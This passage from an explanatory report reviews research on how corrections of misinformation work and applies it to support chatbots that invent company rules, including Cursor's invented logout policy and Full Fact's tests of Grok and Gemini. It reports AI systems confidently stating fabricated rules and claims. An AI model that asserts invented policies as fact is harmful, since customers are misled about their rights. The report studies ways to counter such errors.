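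*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, false claims still had a small influence after being corrected (r = –.05). About 53% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen a claim and its correction would lean further towards the false claim than a randomly chosen person who had seen neither. The result only just reached statistical significance.

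Corrections work better when they supply another cause for the event. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to reduce the effects of misinformation, explains that people try to build a complete account of an event. If a correction removes the cause without replacing it, they often prefer the wrong account to an incomplete one. For example, people are more likely to stop believing that negligence caused a fire if they are told that arson caused it than if they are told only that negligence didn't.

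Cursor's invented rule explained why the editor kept logging people out. Saying "There is no such policy" removes that explanation, so a customer who is still being logged out may suspect that the company has quietly dropped the rule, or that its staff don't know what their own software does. A correction that attributes the logouts to extra sessions opened by version 0.48.9 explains what the customer has seen, and he can check it by counting his sessions. Truell's reply mentioned the session change, but only as a possible cause.

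Ecker and colleagues recommend putting the fact first, mentioning the false claim once with a warning, explaining why it is wrong, and ending on the fact. A company might write, "Your plan covers any number of devices. Our support bot wrongly told a customer that it covers one. A fault in this week's update is logging people out, and we expect to fix it tomorrow. You don't need a second subscription." The opening sentence matters most when customers have never seen the real rule in writing.

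Ecker and colleagues report that corrections generally don't increase false beliefs among people who hadn't heard the original claim, a risk that may worry companies when they deny a false rule. They also advise against putting effort into correcting claims that few people have heard and that do little harm. If a bot misleads one customer who tells nobody, a private apology and a refund are probably enough.

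### Warning people beforehand

The main argument for "prebunking", or warning people before they see a false claim, is that the warning doesn't arrive too late. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* argues that people need some protection in advance because fact-checks spread more slowly than misinformation. The usual method is to show people a weakened example of a misleading technique, such as quoting a fake expert, so that they recognise the technique later.

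This method suits propaganda better than fabrications. A bot that makes up a refund rule uses no trick that customers could learn to spot, and its false answers read like its true ones. Customers can learn only that bots sometimes invent rules, and general warnings like this are weak. In Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis, forewarnings had an effect of r = .16, compared with .38 for rebuttals. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, adds that people have to choose to take part in prebunking and that tests outside the laboratory are rare.

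*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier et al., 2021) tested the same correction at three different times. The 2,683 participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines, with a "true" or "false" tag shown just before each headline, alongside it, or just after they rated it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags. Compared with the control group, participants who had seen tags after rating misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines, and those who had seen them alongside misjudged 8.6% fewer. Tags shown beforehand increased misjudgements by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other.

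Brashier and colleagues think a tag shown after people rate a headline works like feedback on a quiz answer, which people remember well. But the advantage of tagging afterwards came mostly from true headlines. For false ones, a tag afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and a tag alongside the headline lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. People who scroll past a post without judging it may also benefit less, because they have made no guess to compare with the tag.

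In this experiment, the corrections shown "after" a claim came seconds later, so the result gives a company no reason to wait. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well after a delay. While a claim is still spreading, a delay also lets many more people see it. The safest reading is that a correction should come right after the claim, and that an earlier warning can't replace one.

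The benefit may also fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports another experiment with warnings before, during and after false headlines. The warnings helped only briefly, and partisan bias returned. Ecker and colleagues therefore advise repeating corrections. A company could repeat its denial in the help pages and the next release notes, where customers will look when the question comes up again.

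### When corrections make people doubt true claims

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The treatment groups saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

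In the United States, most of the treatments lowered belief in the false claims, but most also lowered belief in the true ones. Fact-checks that emphasised who had made a claim reduced American participants' belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true claims by 0.11. On those figures, someone who meets more than about three true claims for every false one would lose more belief in true claims overall than in false ones. Hoes and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, on the grounds that most people see far more true news than false. This calculation gives every claim equal weight, but one false claim about a medicine may matter more than ten true ones about football transfers.

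Fact-checks worked better than the other treatments, and in the United States they were the only ones that improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. In Poland, news coverage that stressed the dangers of misinformation without putting them in context reduced that ability. None of the treatments had a significant effect in Hong Kong. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the harmful ones.

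The psychologists' consensus statement suggests that some of this scepticism may come from how studies are designed, for example when they show people more false items than true ones. That can't fully explain the scepticism here, because the participants rated more true claims than false ones.

With support bots, the equivalent harm is that a customer ignores a correct answer. Weeks of press coverage about Cursor's bot may have led other companies' customers to doubt real rules, such as a refund deadline. Nobody has measured this. A correction that names the false rule and states the true one seems less likely to cause such doubt than a general warning not to trust bots.

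### Snopes links on Facebook

In experiments, researchers show participants a correction, but on a real platform the correction has to reach people first. *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) examined Facebook photos on which somebody had commented with a link to the fact-checking site Snopes. The researchers collected 249,035 such comments from July and August 2013 and traced 16,672 cascades with more than 62 million shares.

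Users were more likely to delete a reshared photo after someone posted a Snopes link on it. HuffPost puts the increase at fourfold for false rumours and about the same for true ones. People who learned from the link that a story was true should have kept the photo, so many may have deleted it because a friend had publicly questioned it, without reading the link.

Nobody assigned the links at random, so comparing reshares with and without them gives weaker evidence than an experiment would. People whose friends check facts may be quicker to delete a reshare anyway. Cascades also continued to spread despite the corrections. A false tip for spotting two-way mirrors had 140,331 shares and received 1,346 Snopes links, or about one per hundred shares. A chain message about a month with five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays had 1.26 million shares and received 908 links, or about one per 1,400.

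A correction posted under one copy of a false claim doesn't reach people who see other copies, and it disappears if that copy is deleted. While it is up, it can still change the minds of people who read the exchange, even if the person who made the claim isn't persuaded. Ecker and colleagues call this "observational correction".

### Community Notes

Measuring the effect of a note on X is difficult because reposts slow down with age whether or not a note appears.

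*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that community notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62.0%, based on 237,677 repost cascades. The estimate comes from difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time. Suppose posts with a note fall from 100 reposts an hour to 20, while similar posts without one fall from 100 to 50. Assuming both groups would have changed in the same way without the notes, the posts with notes would have fallen to 50 anyway, so the notes removed 30 of those 50 reposts, or 60%.

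Notes also raised the odds that authors deleted their posts by 103.4%. If 5% of authors would have deleted a post without a note, nearly 10% would do so with one.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, relied less on that assumption. They followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, 6,757 of which came to display one. For each of these 6,757 posts, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment its note appeared. They then used the average's later figures to estimate what would have happened without the note. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared one hour earlier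 and found no effect during that hour.

Some control posts may have been more accurate than the posts with notes, since raters had not agreed that the control posts needed one. If true claims fade sooner than false ones, as in the Twitter data, the method would understate the effect of notes.

Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut reposts by 46.1% and views by 13.5% once the notes appeared, but by only 11.6% and 5.5% over the whole life of a post. The overall reductions were smaller because notes appeared late. The study's averages imply that about three quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note came before the note appeared. A note present from the beginning and equally effective throughout would have reduced total reposts by about four times as much.

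Slaughter and colleagues also cite a better figure for the branching process than the earlier example's guess that a correction halves R. In X's own randomised test, notes made users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a post. A cut of that size would lower R from 1.2 to between about 0.8 and 0.9. After a seven-hour delay, the 128 recent shares in the example would then lead to between about 490 and 1,150 more, instead of 192. The test is fairly consistent with the study's own result, because if R is already 0.6 when a note appears, cutting it by a quarter reduces later reposts by about 45%.

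Community Notes on X cover few posts and often disappear. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), only 10.0% of 437,396 notes were ever displayed, and 30.2% of those later disappeared, so about 7% appeared and stayed. Displayed notes attract many more ratings. People who usually agree with a note's author tend to support it and people who usually disagree tend to vote it down, so the note can lose the broad agreement that put it on display. Notes about health and politics and notes on posts by influential users were more likely to disappear.

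A note about an invented software rule might last longer, because the dispute has no obvious political sides. But the median delay of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok would have been too long in the Cursor case, where the co-founder replied in about three hours.

### A denial from the company

The company whose bot made the mistake is in a good position to correct it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation. They also found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when time had passed. All three conditions apply to an official support email that a busy thread has discussed for three hours.

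Customers who doubt the denial probably doubt the company's honesty more than its knowledge of its own rules, and Ecker and colleagues note that a corrector's perceived trustworthiness may matter more than its expertise. The company can address this doubt in a way a fact-checker can't, because telling customers they may use several devices gives them permission that they can hold it to. A health agency can only report the evidence about a vaccine. A refund also helps, because it costs the company money.

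A denial works for invented restrictions because it is good news for customers. When Air Canada's bot invented a benefit, the correction cost the customer money, so he had good reason to resist it. In such cases, honouring the false promise may be cheaper than trying to correct it, at least if only a few customers have heard it.

A company often knows that a rule is false before it knows the cause of the problem that prompted the rule. Waiting for the full explanation would give customers a better correction, but a false claim that is already spreading would reach more people in the meantime. It seems best to deny the rule at once, promise an explanation, and post the cause in the same place when engineers find it. Nobody appears to have tested this two-step correction against a single late one.

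Wording could also matter. Wack and Warren cite a four-country experiment in which people were more willing to engage with corrections framed as confirmations than with refutations. For example, "Yes, you can use several devices" confirms something customers already believed, without repeating the false rule as "No, we don't limit devices" does.

### Labels and deleted threads

Platforms can attach warnings to claims found to be false. Glauser describes a study by Cameron Martel and David Rand in which more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines. Fact-checkers' warnings lowered belief in the false ones by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%.

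An "AI-generated" label doesn't identify any statement as false. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, it made people doubt true headlines as much as false ones. Ecker and colleagues report that corrections of a particular post work better on social media than general warnings. An AI label on a support reply is therefore a weak correction, although it has the advantage of appearing at the same time as the error.

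Brashier and colleagues mention that when only some false stories carry a warning, readers may take the others to be accurate. If a company labels only some of its bots' replies, customers may likewise assume that a person wrote and checked the rest. The better reason to label every reply is to tell customers they are dealing with a bot, which might reduce their anger if an answer turns out to be wrong. Labels also make the company easier to believe if it later denies what a bot said, since most people know that bots make mistakes.

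Removing a thread is fast and stops new readers from finding the false claim there, but it also hides the denial, as happened at Cursor. If 10,000 people read a thread before the company replies and 2,000 of them would have returned, removing it keeps those 2,000 from seeing the correction there. Screenshots of the thread still circulate. Some readers will also suspect the company of hiding something, even if the moderators acted on their own, as volunteers on Reddit often do.

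No study appears to compare removing a thread with locking it and pinning the denial at the top. Locking stops new replies from repeating the claim and making it more familiar, and pinning puts the correction where late readers see it first. Removal makes more sense when the thread itself does harm, for example by naming an innocent man as a killer.

### Correcting the chatbot

A denial may change what people believe, but the bot can repeat its false answer to the next person who asks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has tested whether published corrections change chatbots' answers. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing the fact-check and again afterwards.

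In August 2026 Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from afterwards. Counting each model separately, there were 60 wrong answers before and seven after. For example, all the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair window corrected themselves. Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles.

Some of the improvement might be luck, because language models can give different answers to the same question. But luck alone should also have turned some right answers wrong, and the list has only one new error. This argument holds only if the reporters repeated every question, including those the models had answered correctly. Other news outlets may also have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and Full Fact had no comparison set of claims it left uncorrected. It also doesn't say how many questions there were, so readers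 can't calculate an error rate.

Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks of those claims were already online, so the check doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer channel, and said that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures themselves.

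Most of the errors involved mislabelled videos or AI-generated pictures that people had posted. A few look more like the models' own inventions, and correcting one fabrication doesn't stop a model from producing another in the same answer. Grok correctly said that the British prime minister had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country, but falsely added that Mamdani had accused Britain of losing its "moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped that claim and said instead that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

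A company has more control over its support bot than Full Fact has over Grok. It can add a page that states the true rule for the bot to find, and it can instruct the bot to pass on questions that no page covers. It then has to test the bot repeatedly, because a bot that invents a rule in one conversation out of five has an 11% chance of getting through ten test conversations without a mistake, and about a 1% chance of getting through twenty. These steps protect later customers but don't help those who have already read the false answer.

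### Corrections made through a bot

People who correct others in public often get abuse for it, which may discourage them from doing it again. Making the correction through a bot may help. In Kevin Caramancion's study, *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, 72% of the corrections people wrote themselves drew personal attacks within 24 hours, while none of those made through Grok did. The study covered five false claims, including vaccine myths and claims that mass shootings were staged, with ten randomly picked corrections of each kind for each claim.

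Even with only 50 corrections of each kind, chance can't explain so wide a gap, but the way Caramancion selected corrections and counted replies might. He included only corrections that had received at least one reply. A person's own correction qualifies only if somebody answers it, but a user who tags Grok normally gets an answer from Grok itself. If he counted those answers as replies, many of the Grok corrections may have had no human replies, and so no chance of an attack. Bobek and colleagues found that most of Grok's answers receive no replies, which makes this more likely.

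The two groups also differ in tone. Caramancion counted a reply that only asked Grok whether a claim was true as a correction, while people in the other group told someone directly that they were wrong. A polite question might attract less abuse even without a bot. He also counted only attacks on the person making the correction, so his figures exclude insults aimed at Grok. He describes the result as an association and does not claim that Grok prevents hostility.

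If the effect is real, more people could start correcting false claims, and the first person to express doubt in a thread can change what everyone else concludes. But Grok's verdicts would be no more accurate, and someone who uses it to correct another AI's fabrication may get a second fabrication. For an invented company rule, posting a link to the company's denial is safer.

### How the corrections compare

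The table lists the corrections with the best evidence first. The strength column refers to their effect on belief or sharing, and the last column marks those with evidence only from human-made claims.

| Correction | Strength of evidence | Speed | Reach | Claims tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed refutation that gives the true cause | Strong; many experiments and several meta-analyses | Slow if the cause is unknown | Whoever sees it | Human-made only |
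| "False" warning from fact-checkers | Strong in experiments | Slow; somebody must check the claim first | Everyone who later sees the labelled post, but not copies | Human-made only |
| Community Note | Fairly strong; two large field studies without random assignment, plus X's own test | Usually hours | Everyone who later sees the post, but only 10% of notes appear | Posts by X users; not tested on bots' fabrications |
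| Denial by the institution | Moderate; corrections from the original source work better | Minutes to hours if staff are watching | Readers of the thread, and more if the press reports it | Human-made only, apart from the Cursor case |
| Verdict from a bot such as Grok | Moderate for belief; weak for reducing abuse | About a minute after somebody asks | Typically a few dozen viewers | Mostly human-made |
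| Warning people beforehand | Moderate; weaker than rebuttals on average | Before the claim appears | People who take part | Human-made only |
| Comment linking to a fact-check | Weak to moderate; more deletions, but cascades continue | Often soon after the post | People who see that copy | Human-made only |
| Correcting the chatbot | Weak to moderate; Full Fact's before-and-after test had no comparison group | Days in Full Fact's test | Only people who ask later | Mostly human-made, with a few model errors |
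| "AI-generated" label | Weak as a correction; lowers belief in true claims too | Immediate | Every direct reader, until somebody crops it out | Human-made stories and AI-written posts, but no spontaneous fabrications |
| Removing the thread | None found | Fast | Stops new readers of that thread, but not copies | None |
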